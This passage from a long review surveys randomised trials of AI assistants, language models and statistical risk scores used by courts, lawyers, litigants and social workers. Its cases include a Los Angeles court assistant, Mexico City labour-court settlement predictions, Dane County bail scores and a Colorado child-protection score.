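The students were new to this work, whereas court staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. The two groups also seem to make opposite mistakes. The students rejected too much, and the assistant made them more lenient overall. The court had approved nearly everything, so an assistant would have to make its staff stricter. Even if students with ten minutes would drop an unfounded objection, staff with four minutes per case might not act on a warning.

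The students' conditions could also have made the assistant look less useful than it would be in court. Even the students without it had an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks, and more than twice as much time as court staff. Hurried staff working alone might miss far more defects, so the assistant could help them more. But over-reliance could grow over months of use, which a four-hour session can't reveal. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

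GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models are much better at applying rules to documents. A newer assistant would probably make fewer mistakes for students to correct, so the combination's small lead over the assistant could easily disappear, even as the combination became more accurate.

The researchers also tested the assistant for bias by replacing defendants' names with names common among different racial groups and among men or women. Its average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. This tested only the assistant, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would follow its recommendations equally often for every defendant. Green and Chen's participants did not follow risk scores equally often for every defendant.

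### Highlighting and summaries

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested simpler help, without recommendations, in *Building a Better Lawyer*. They asked 206 law students to find particular passages in legal complaints, the documents that begin lawsuits, and to judge the complaints' quality. Some students saw a model's one-sentence summary, some saw text a model had highlighted, some saw both, and the rest saw neither.

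Highlighting cut the time students needed by about 30%, with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries made no difference, and the two together saved less time than highlighting alone. A plausible reason is that highlighting shows readers where to look, while a summary adds reading and doesn't show where its content came from. Neither improved the quality of the work.

The choice of what to highlight also seems to matter. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two specialist employees checked a model's summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words the model had given most weight reduced the time per complaint from 148 to 83 seconds. Highlighting the words shared by the summary and the complaint saved no time. With only two participants, the result is merely suggestive.

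### Drafting with a language model

Lawyers also use language models to write letters and memos, and several randomised trials have measured the effect. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), some law students were given access to GPT-4, and graders marked the work without knowing who had used it. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. Where it did improve, the weakest students gained most.

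Newer tools produced clearer gains in quality. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared students working without AI with students using either o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons in steps before it answers, or Vincent AI, a legal tool that bases its answers on sources it retrieves. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), 127 students at two law schools took part, and both tools substantially improved quality in four of the six assignments. Productivity rose in five of the six, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. The o1-preview model made the students' analysis deeper, while Vincent AI did not increase the number of fabrications in their work.

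A third trial, by four professors at the University of Minnesota, tested whether students who use AI early in a project understand the law less well later. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 students summarised a set of legal sources, applied the law to a client's problem and then revised their memos. Those who used AI for the summary did 50% to 70% better on it. They also did better on the client's problem, which everyone had to analyse without AI. The researchers had predicted that early use would harm comprehension, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's account of the study.

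In the last stage, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their memos with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. The professors concluded that AI can replace careful thinking as well as support it. They may be right, but chance could explain part of this pattern. If a few students got high marks partly through luck or a generous grader, their revised memos would tend to score lower however they revised them. The experiment had no group that revised without AI, which would have shown how much of the decline was due to the model.

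None of these three drafting trials shows whether the students improved on what the model would have written alone. The trials also graded documents rather than scoring decisions against outcomes, so a memo with a higher grade may still recommend the wrong course.

### A tool that experienced staff liked but did not need

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with working adjudicators at Colorado's unemployment agency, with less encouraging results. An adjudicator must find out why a claimant left a job, and the claimant and employer often give conflicting accounts. The researchers trained the models on past claims to suggest topics to pursue and draft follow-up questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. They then ran a randomised trial on past claims, and the agency's quality-assurance staff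 rated the results.

The adjudicators rated the tool highly, and the questions produced with it were substantially better than those in the agency's old files. But adjudicators in the trial who worked without the tool wrote questions that were just as good, and did so just as quickly. If the agency had compared the new questions only with its old ones, it would have credited the tool with an improvement that the tool didn't cause. The trial itself may have raised everyone's standards, perhaps because the adjudicators knew that their questions would be rated.

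Experience might explain why these adjudicators gained less than the law students. Many already kept their own banks of questions, so a model that drafted more added little. The tool may have made different adjudicators' work more alike, which would be valuable in an agency where a claimant's result depends partly on who handles the file. The agency's data had to stay on its own secure system, so the researchers used models that could run there rather than the strongest ones available.

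### Judges and models given the same appeal

A model that tends to make different mistakes from a judge could be a useful check on the judge. *Judge AI* found such a difference by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was a military leader who had supported an army that committed war crimes, and the question was whether a conviction required proof that he had directed his support specifically at those crimes. Some judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and others received one that favoured reversing it. The defendant was described as either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who had ridiculed the tribunal.

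The experimenters considered the defendant's character legally irrelevant to the appeal, but the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant defendant than that of the remorseful one. The precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. GPT-4o followed the precedent, and the defendant's character had no detectable effect on its decisions. The model and the judges differed most when the precedent supported the conviction of the remorseful defendant, which the model upheld in all 25 runs and the judges upheld about 40% of the time.

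None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A colleague who reviewed those reasons would have found ordinary legal argument and might have felt the same sympathy. A model whose predictions didn't depend on the defendant's character would at least have given a different answer, which could have prompted the judge to reconsider. Three judges also reversed the conviction after giving reasons that supported upholding it. A model that compared each judge's reasons with her decision could probably have caught those slips, regardless of which decision was correct.

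This kind of check depends on which model a court uses. Three of eight further runs, on newer models that could read the full documents, showed the same kind of sympathy effect as the judges, and one showed the reverse. The cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o had received in full, although the paper suggests that it missed them because it had received some other documents only as summaries.

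The contrast over sympathy also disappeared in a more ordinary case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a dispute about a car accident that 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. The injured passenger had $750,000 in damages for pain and suffering. Nebraska law allowed her to recover the full amount, while Kansas law, as presented in the experiment, capped such damages at $250,000. Judges sitting in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Judges in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived.

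GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The judges seemed to dislike the cap, since 31% of them applied it, although the law required it in 46% of their cases. Results again varied by model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time, but GPT-4.1, the model behind the Los Angeles assistant, was right only half the time.

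### Which side was wrong

Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were errors, because South Dakota's standard gives judges discretion. It lists several connections to weigh, including the place of the injury, and they think a judge could reasonably choose the state where the accident happened. One judge chose Kansas for this reason and because the rental car and the medical treatment also connected the case to that state.

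Formalists want judges to apply the law as written, while legal realists believe that judges do, and sometimes should, depart from it to avoid unjust results. A realist could see the judges' reluctance to cap a badly injured woman's damages as good judgment, and the model's perfect score as a cause for concern.

*Judge AI* also argues that GPT-4o decided like law students, and that anyone who thinks it decided better than the judges must also think students make better judges. This argument is weaker than it seems, because students could be better at following a precedent in one exercise and still be worse at running a trial or assessing a witness. The judges' pattern of decisions also wasn't clearly wise. They upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal than when it favoured upholding it, which no theory of good judging supports, though with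 only 31 judges this could be chance.

Whether a judge and a model could achieve complementarity depends on this dispute. If the formal law supplies the right answer, GPT-5 made no mistakes in the accident case, and a judge could only match its answers or do worse. If justice sometimes requires departing from the formal law, the model is wrong in some cases where judges are right, and a court could benefit from using both. The model's answer would still be useful to a judge who had misread where the passenger lived, which Posner and Saran suggest happened in some cases. She would correct the mistake, while a judge who had meant to avoid the cap would have to decide whether she could justify doing so.

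### Judges working with a model

In both experiments the judges and the models worked separately, so neither shows how a judge would respond to a model's answer. There seem to be no experiments yet that give working judges a recommended outcome in a civil case and score the result. The closest evidence comes from criminal risk scores, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

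In the largest trial with judges, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, a research and drafting assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law instead of that training, and the third got only the course. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases, with an increase of 6.3% at the median level of exposure.

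Appeals fell slightly, so the extra speed did not obviously make decisions worse. But appeals are a weak measure of accuracy, because a wronged litigant may not be able to afford one. The trial also didn't test whether judges could tell good advice from bad. Judges mainly used the tool to explain legal concepts and help with drafting, though The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that in about a fifth of requests, they asked it to evaluate a decision or supply the reasoning. Judges with the specific training were more likely to decide for themselves and use the tool only to write up their reasons.

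A court that gives its judges algorithmic recommendations may face little public pressure to ensure that the judges check them. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They rated decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a person. That gap closed when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal.

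## A field trial of outcome predictions in Mexico City's labour court

Classroom exercises can reduce litigants' optimism bias, but the students who take part are not suing for money they need to live on. Joyce Sadka, Enrique Seira and Christopher Woodruff tested a statistical remedy by giving people with cases at Mexico's largest labour court predictions of how those cases would end. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (2024), the published account, reports that the predictions nearly doubled settlement rates. The working paper (2018, revised 2020) gives detailed figures. The trial compared parties who received a prediction with parties who did not, and it mainly measured whether they settled rather than whether they forecast more accurately.

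### Dismissal claims

Mexico has no unemployment insurance, but an employer that dismisses a worker for almost any reason owes her at least 90 days' wages. More than 95% of the court's cases come from workers who say they were never paid. The law allows three months to decide a case, but about 30% of those filed in 2011 were still open at the end of 2015. Around 55% of cases settle, compared with 80–90% in richer countries.

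Even a worker who wins may get nothing, because her employer can hide its assets or declare bankruptcy. Workers collected money in only 24% of past cases that ended in a judgment. Across all past cases, they received about half of the legal minimum on average.

The parties were far more hopeful than these figures justify. In the first group of cases, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, and employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%. These add up to 147%, although only one side can win. The researchers' model gave the workers a 41% chance. Only about a third of workers knew about the 90 days' wages, and many could not say what their lawsuit asked for. The workers' lawyers were as overconfident as their clients, much like the American litigators who overrated their cases.

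### What the parties saw

The researchers built their prediction tool, which they called the calculator, from 5,005 cases that workers filed in 2011 and that had ended by December 2015. It used facts from the worker's first filing, such as her wage, length of service, working hours and type of lawyer. An earlier version used 2,158 cases from one division of the court.

One sample sheet was for a worker who had earned 350 pesos a day, about $17.50, for six years. The law entitled the worker to about 44,100 pesos. The model predicted a 65% chance of a settlement, worth 26,100 pesos on average, and a 3% chance of a judgment that paid 50,900. Otherwise, the worker would get nothing. The predicted average payment across all outcomes was 18,700 pesos.

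The trial had three phases. The first covered cases at any stage, the second covered cases at their first hearing, and the third covered dismissed workers who had come to the court for information but had not yet hired a lawyer. The researchers randomly chose which cases or days would get predictions. An assistant spent about five minutes explaining each prediction sheet and warned that it described averages, not the particular case.

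| | Ongoing cases | First hearings | Before hiring a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | March–May 2016 | October 2016–February 2017 | May 2017–August 2018 |
| Cases or workers | 636 | 1,096 | 1,929 |
| Number given predictions | 315 | 768 | 925 |
| Who got the sheet | Everyone present | Everyone present | The worker |
| Settled without predictions | 6.2% that day | 16.5% that day | 38.7% within two months |
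| Increase with predictions | 5.2 points | 3.9 points (could be chance) | 6.4 points |

In ongoing cases, both sides got the same sheet. At first hearings, they got different sheets, on the advice of the court's conciliators (staff who help parties negotiate). Both sheets showed the likely settlement. The worker's also showed how often workers collected nothing in court, while the employer's showed how much successful workers had collected. The figures came from the same records, but each side saw the one that made going to trial look worst. The first-hearing phase therefore tested statistical persuasion as much as a neutral forecast.

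### Settlement rose only when the worker was there

Workers attended only 18% of hearings, because their lawyers could appear for them. When the worker was present, predictions raised the same-day settlement rate by 15.5 percentage points in ongoing cases, from 19%, and by 14.1 points at first hearings, from 27%. When only the worker's lawyer was present to receive them, the increases were 2.6 and 0.6 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The effect appeared among workers with private lawyers. Too few workers had public lawyers, whose services are free, to show whether the effect differed for them.

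Workers who attend their hearings may differ from those who don't. For instance, they may come because a settlement is already close. The researchers could partly check for this because the court assigns hearing times at random, and workers were more likely to attend the earliest and latest hearings. Accounting for such differences hardly changed the result.

After 42 months, there was still no sign of an effect on settlements in cases where the worker had been absent. If lawyers had only needed time to consult their absent clients, settlements should have caught up by then. Sadka and colleagues conclude that private lawyers probably did not pass the predictions on, but they infer this from the settlements because nobody recorded what lawyers told their clients.

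The lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one. In CSAE's *Bargaining through Agents Podcast Transcript* (2025), Seira says the effect stayed constant for four years. The working paper's estimates imply that, when the worker was present at the hearing, predictions raised the settlement rate by about 15 percentage points that day and 9 points after 42 months, though the later difference could be due to chance. Averaged over all hearings, including the many that workers missed, the long-term effect was close to zero. The raw settlement rates, 48% with predictions and 41% without, are not directly comparable, because 71% of the cases with predictions were at their first hearing, compared with 51% of the others, and cases settle more readily early on.

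The predictions may not account for all of the immediate effect either. In ongoing cases, assistants also asked the parties whether they wanted to delay the hearing and negotiate with a conciliator. A leaflet advertising the conciliators had no effect by itself. But when the researchers asked other parties to talk to a conciliator without showing them a prediction, more of them settled. *Labour Justice Reform in Mexico* (Sadka and Molina, 2025) puts the increase at 25%. *Information and mediation to improve labor courts*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network that helped fund the trial, says that settlement nearly doubled.

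### Why a lawyer might not pass on a prediction

Private lawyers usually charge about 2,000 pesos ($100) to file a case and take 30% of whatever the worker collects. The filing fee is much more than a standard filing costs them, so they can profit even from a hopeless case. They demand 86% more than public lawyers do in similar cases but recover no more. In about 40% of past cases with private lawyers, the worker would have ended up worse off after fees and delay.

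The 30% share gives the lawyer a reason to want a large payment, but lawyer and client may differ on how long to wait for it and how much risk to take. The typical lawyer in the survey had more than 30 cases under way, so a win in one could offset a loss in another. A worker has one case and often no wages. The median worker valued 1,500 pesos in a year's time about the same as 1,000 pesos now, a discount rate of 50% a year.

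Suppose her employer offers 6,000 pesos today, and a judgment in three years might bring 50,000. The table shows what waiting is worth, assuming for illustration that the lawyer's discount rate is 10%. The lawyer takes 30% of either payment, so the fee doesn't affect which is better for her.

| Who is deciding | Chance of collecting | Discount rate | Value today of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, before seeing a prediction | 79% | 50% | 11,700 pesos |
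| Worker, if she accepts the prediction | 24% | 50% | 3,600 pesos |
| Lawyer, if he accepts the prediction | 24% | 10% | 9,000 pesos |

The worker should refuse the offer if she trusts her own estimate and take it if she trusts the model's. Her lawyer should prefer to wait even if he agrees with the model completely. If he shows her the sheet, she may accept an offer that he would rather refuse. (She could also use the sheet to ask for more than 6,000 pesos.)

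In this example, though, waiting is worth only about 900 pesos ($45) more to the lawyer than his share of the offer. The time he spends on a few extra hearings could be worth more than that, although one more hearing takes little extra time for a lawyer with many cases in the same building. A lawyer might also keep the prediction from his client for a more innocent reason. The survey found lawyers as overconfident as their clients, so many may have thought the prediction was wrong for their case.

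### A small change in belief

Few workers changed their minds as much as the one in the table. The best evidence comes from the workers without lawyers, whom the researchers questioned again a few minutes after explaining the sheet. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2019) report in *Information and Lawyer Quality* that these workers initially put their chance of winning at 89% on average, and 44% were certain they would win. The model gave them a 24% chance of collecting anything from a judgment. After seeing this, they lowered their estimate by about six points, only a tenth of the gap, and some may have done so just to be polite.

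The model in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) shows how a modest change could still produce some settlements. In the model, optimistic parties delay because each expects new evidence to prove them right. They wait as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost of delay, but settle at once if decisive evidence arrives.

The worker's 79% and the employer's 68% add up to 47 points more than 100%. If good news for the worker would lead to a settlement of 50,000 pesos, the two sides together expect to gain 23,500 pesos from decisive news, although one side can gain only what the other loses. With a 5% chance of such news in the next month, waiting seems to be worth 1,175 pesos to them. If each side became six points less confident, waiting would seem to be worth 875 pesos. If a month's delay cost them 1,000 pesos in total, that drop in confidence would lead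 them to settle instead of waiting.

This explains only the cases that were already close to settling. Others may have settled because the parties learned something from the sheet besides the chance of winning, such as how long a judgment takes or what similar workers had accepted. Only 29% of settlements with predictions were within 25% of the predicted amount, compared with 24% of those without, so the parties did not simply adopt the model's figure.

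### Payouts, hardship and fairness

Nearly 90% of the ongoing and first-hearing cases had ended by 2020. Among workers who had been present, predictions made almost no difference to the average amount awarded, after fees and discounting for delay. But predictions did improve results on a measure similar to a logarithm, which gives more weight to the difference between nothing and a small payment. They seem to have helped some workers get a modest settlement instead of nothing, while a few others may have given up a large award. J-PAL's statement that the trial led to "higher-valued payouts" is therefore true of the typical worker at best.

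The calculation probably understates the benefit of settling, because it counts court awards in full even when the employer never paid them. Workers who got a prediction before hiring a lawyer also reported less hardship two months later. They were about seven percentage points less likely to have lacked money for food, and less likely by a similar amount to have stopped paying for a basic service such as water or electricity. Their reported happiness did not change measurably.

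These results don't show that the settlements were fair. The worker on the sample sheet was legally entitled to 44,100 pesos, and similar workers settled for 26,100. Accepting that amount may be sensible when the court is slow and employers evade its judgments, but the employer still keeps 18,000 pesos that the worker is legally owed. Sadka and colleagues acknowledge that the model builds in any biases in past decisions and assumes that employers will go on avoiding payment. If the court became better at collecting awards, workers who relied on a model trained on its old cases would accept too little.

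The trial also didn't show whether a party and the model together forecast better than either alone, because the researchers didn't compare the parties' revised estimates with case outcomes.

### Choosing a lawyer

Many dismissed workers find a lawyer through intermediaries, known as *coyotes*, who wait outside the courthouse and collect a fee for each client. The 2019 paper found that lawyers hired this way settled fewer cases, dropped more and wrote poorer filings. Some workers said they had never brought the lawsuits that the court had on record in their names, and lawyers hired through coyotes had filed 70% of these suits. The researchers suspect that some lawyers sued in a worker's name, took a payment from the employer and dropped the case.

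Giving workers a prediction before they hired anyone reduced the share who sued through such a lawyer by 3.3 percentage points, or nearly half. It did not measurably improve the predicted quality of the filings overall. A later paper, *Accessing Higher Quality Justice* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2025), reports that informed workers hired better lawyers and were more satisfied with them. Workers who know that most judgments pay nothing may be less swayed by promises of a large award.

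Predictions helped more when workers were also given a practical next step. In the 2019 paper, predictions alone raised the share of workers who had resolved their dispute within two months by 5 percentage points. The increase was 16 points when the researchers also gave the worker a letter inviting her employer to meet a conciliator. Sadka and Molina report that 51% of workers attended the meeting with their employer, and 70% of those settled the same day.

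These results influenced Mexico's 2019 labour law, which Sadka helped to draft. Most workers must now attend a conciliation meeting before they can sue, and a lawyer may accompany them but not represent them. By Sadka and Molina's count, the share of disputes that settled without a lawsuit rose from 72% in 2018 to 83% in 2024. The number of these settlements fell, from about 576,000 to 452,000, but the share rose because lawsuits fell faster, from about 227,000 to 95,000. Some workers may have settled instead of suing, and others may have given up, but the national figures don't show how many did each. They also don't isolate the effect of predictions, because the law changed many other things.

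In early 2025 the researchers were preparing new work at Mexico City's conciliation centre, which may include giving information to the parties. No comparable trial seems to have given predicted outcomes to insurers or professional mediators yet.

### Who should receive the second opinion

The Mexican results suggest that litigants should receive predictions directly, preferably before they hire a lawyer whose income depends on their decision. If a law firm buys a prediction tool, its forecasts may improve without its clients ever seeing them. Court rules could require the firm to show clients the estimate, though a lawyer who disagrees with it could still persuade them to disregard it.

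A lawyer might be able to give the second opinion instead of a model. For the 2019 paper, the researchers paid eight practising labour lawyers to predict the results of old cases, with bonuses for accuracy. Their predictions of how much workers would collect were about right on average. These lawyers had no client to please and no fee that depended on the result of the case. A short consultation with such a lawyer might correct a worker's expectations as well as the calculator did, but it would cost more, and the trial did not compare the two.

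Whoever supplies the prediction should have no stake in it either. The Mexican sheets came from researchers working with the court. An insurer that valued the cyclist's claim at $70,000 and hoped to settle it for $50,000 would have little reason to show her its model's estimate, and would benefit from showing her one that was too low.

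## Field trials of risk scores given to judges and caseworkers

Unlike the Mexican trial, which gave predictions to the people whose money was at stake, two American trials gave risk scores to officials making decisions about other people. One involved bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, and the other involved social workers in Colorado choosing which reports of child abuse to investigate. Both trials randomized which cases came with a score, so decisions made with it could be compared with decisions made without it. Records of how often officials override a tool can't show whether it helps them, because nobody knows what they would have decided without it.

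### Bail hearings in Dane County

People still in jail after an arrest in Dane County usually appear within two days before a court commissioner, who acts as the judge at this stage. The judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases the arrestee without payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings of three to seven minutes. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer speak, and the judge has the charges, a police affidavit and a computer for checking the arrestee's record.

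The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors covering the arrestee's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or sex. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The judge may ignore the recommendation.

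From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge received a printout of the score and recommendation in roughly half of cases, chosen more or less at random. Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed early results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used 1,891 cases from the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. They could calculate the formula's recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

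### Measuring mistakes that stay hidden

Ben-Michael and colleagues treat the bail decision as a forecast of what the arrestee would do if released on a signature bond. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again, and a false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again.

Police records reveal a judge's false negatives but not the false positives, because once the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how the arrestee would have behaved on a signature bond. This selective labels problem prevents anyone from calculating the judge's error rate.

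Randomisation makes it possible to calculate how the error rate changes, because both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If more of these people get a signature bond in one group, fewer of them must be getting cash bail in that group. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 cases in each group.

| | No new arrest on a signature bond | New arrest on a signature bond |
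|---|---|---|
| **Judge gives a signature bond** | Correct: 600 without the score, 610 with it | False negative: 150 without the score, 140 with it |
| **Judge sets cash bail** | False positive: number unknown, but 10 fewer with the score | Correct: number unknown, but 10 more with the score |

In this example, the score prevents 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases, although the total number of mistakes remains unknown.

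An insurer could use the same method for fraud, which it discovers only in the claims it investigates. Suppose it hides its model's fraud score from adjusters in a random half of claims, and the adjusters investigate the same number of claims in each half. If they find ten more frauds in the half with scores, they have also missed about ten fewer there.

### What changed when the judge saw the score

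The counts below come from an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| Judge's decision | Formula's recommendation | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| **All cases** | | **943** | **948** |

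The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the score and 24.5% with it, so seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement by about a fifth. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so the score affected which defendants got cash bail more than it affected how many did.

Despite these changes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in false positives, false negatives or total errors, either overall or for men, women, white or non-white arrestees. The judge also showed no clear improvement in choosing which recommendations to reject. The trial therefore provided no evidence of augmentation, and so none of complementarity.

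### The score or a language model on its own

The score never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only calculate a best and a worst case for how it would have done. The table shows two kinds of disagreement between the judge and the formula. In 195 of the cases without the score, the judge gave a signature bond when the formula would have set cash bail. Police records show which of those people were arrested again, and so whether the judge or the formula was right. In 89 cases the judge set cash bail when the formula would not have, and it is unknown whether those people would have been arrested again without it.

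Suppose that none of those 89 people would have been arrested again, which is the best case for the formula. The formula would still have produced more false positives than the judge unless more than half of the other 195 were arrested again. Only about a quarter of arrestees in the whole sample were. The paper's calculation is more elaborate and narrows the range by using both groups and the arrestees' characteristics.

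They found that the score alone would have produced substantially more false positives (unnecessary cash bail) than the judge, with no clear difference in false negatives (releases followed by a new arrest). The judge was clearly better overall if a false positive does at least 1.78 times as much harm as a false negative. Below that ratio, neither was clearly better.

The researchers also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge and would have produced more false positives in every group of arrestees. Llama 3 had neither the police affidavit nor the lawyers' arguments, and the much stronger models that now exist would also lack them if given the same inputs.

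### When to show the score, and when to follow it

A score that doesn't help on average might still help in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for two rules, one for when to show the judge the recommendation and one for when the judge should simply follow it. They considered only simple rules whose output can change in just one direction as the risk ratings rise.

The rule for showing the judge the recommendation selects the cases where seeing it reduced the judge's errors. The rule for following the recommendation is more cautious because some outcomes are missing, which partly hides the score's errors. It replaces the judge's decision only where the score would do better even under the worst assumption about those outcomes.

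Both rules used the score only for arrestees with the violence flag and fairly high risk ratings for missing court and for a new arrest. Showing the score only in those cases would prevent about ten errors per 1,000 cases, compared with never showing it. Following the score only where the second rule allows would prevent about four, under the worst-case assumption. A court could reasonably decide that gains this small don't justify running the system.

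### The full trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues had only about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present their results as an illustration of the method. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) cover the whole trial in the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. In its summary, they again report that judges moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a rating of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference.

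Outcomes hardly changed. People were arrested again in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, and the researchers found no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. They suggest that the score was a weak predictor, since people rated high risk for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those rated low risk. They also suggest that bail itself may have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

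If that estimate is right, even an excellent score could not have achieved much. Among people with a rating of 5, cash bail replaced a signature bond for 13 of every 100. If 5% of those 13 respond to bail, the change prevents less than one case of misbehaviour per 100 people.

The estimate also exposes a weakness in how Ben-Michael and colleagues define a correct decision. They count cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested again on a signature bond, even if that person would also be arrested again on cash bail. The earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues separated "preventable" cases, where cash bail would prevent the new arrest, from "risky" ones, where it wouldn't. This distinction is closer to what a court wants to know, but it requires stronger assumptions.

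New arrests are also a strange test of the judges' decisions, because Wisconsin judges may set cash bail only as high as needed to make the arrestee return to court. The 2024 version of the paper also examined missed court dates, and for these the score alone made clearly more errors than the judge.

The method also assumes that the printout affected arrestees only through the judge's choice of bond. Greiner and colleagues describe another possible route, through supervision. When a judge referred someone for supervision, staff generally used the level the formula recommended if the case had a printout, and their own judgement if it didn't. If the level of supervision changed how people behaved after release, it would account for part of the measured difference. The lawyers saw the printout too, so the trial tested giving the score to both the judge and the lawyers.

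According to a county memo (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), Dane County planned to start printing the score for every eligible defendant in custody in January 2020, seven months before the trial's interim report.

### Judges who learn from the score

The same judge decided cases with and without the score, and experience with one kind could have changed how the judge handled the other. Suppose a judge decides 70 of 100 cases correctly without a score and 74 with one. After months of seeing scores, she learns which parts of a criminal record matter and gets 74 right without one. A trial that randomises each case would then find no difference, even though the scores had made her more accurate in both groups of cases.

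The trial can also underestimate the harm of showing judges scores in every case. Automation bias may build up slowly when a judge sees a score in only half of her cases, and faster once she sees one in all of them.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that randomising case by case generally gives biased estimates when people adapt like this. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with the problem. Imai and colleagues had checked whether the Dane County judge's decisions depended on which earlier cases came with a score. They found no sign of this, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

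Wang and Baiocchi propose a "double wedge" design, which randomises decision-makers instead of cases. Some always have the tool, some never do, some get it at staggered dates, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered dates. Comparing new users with people who have never had the tool measures its immediate effect, and comparing long-term users with new ones measures the added effect of habitual use. The decisions people make just after losing the tool show whether using it improved or damaged their own skills.

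Even a basic version with five periods needs at least ten decision-makers, so a large insurer could run it easily but a county with a handful of judges could not. The estimates are also noisier than those from randomising cases.

The effect of risk scores may change considerably as judges see them repeatedly. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a Texas county that introduced risk scores overnight. Releases without payment rose and pretrial detention fell, but neither effect lasted more than two months. The study did not randomise the scores, but a short trial there might have been very misleading.

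### A score for child-protection teams

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to review reports of child abuse and neglect, and send an investigator in about 30% of cases. The tool being tested gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. It uses several hundred facts, mainly about the household's history with the agency, but not the new allegation.

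The team hears the allegation read aloud, looks up the score, and talks until everyone agrees. The tool makes no recommendation. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children. The teams' notes show that they consulted the score at least 73% of the time it was available.

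The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. The trial could therefore compare harm directly instead of classifying each decision as right or wrong, so it avoided the gap in the Dane County data.

Children in households with visible scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%.

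This is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence of augmentation. The main result only just passes the usual threshold for significance. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of extreme values. They detected no change in repeat reports or removals from home, though the trial was too small to detect even large effects on removals.

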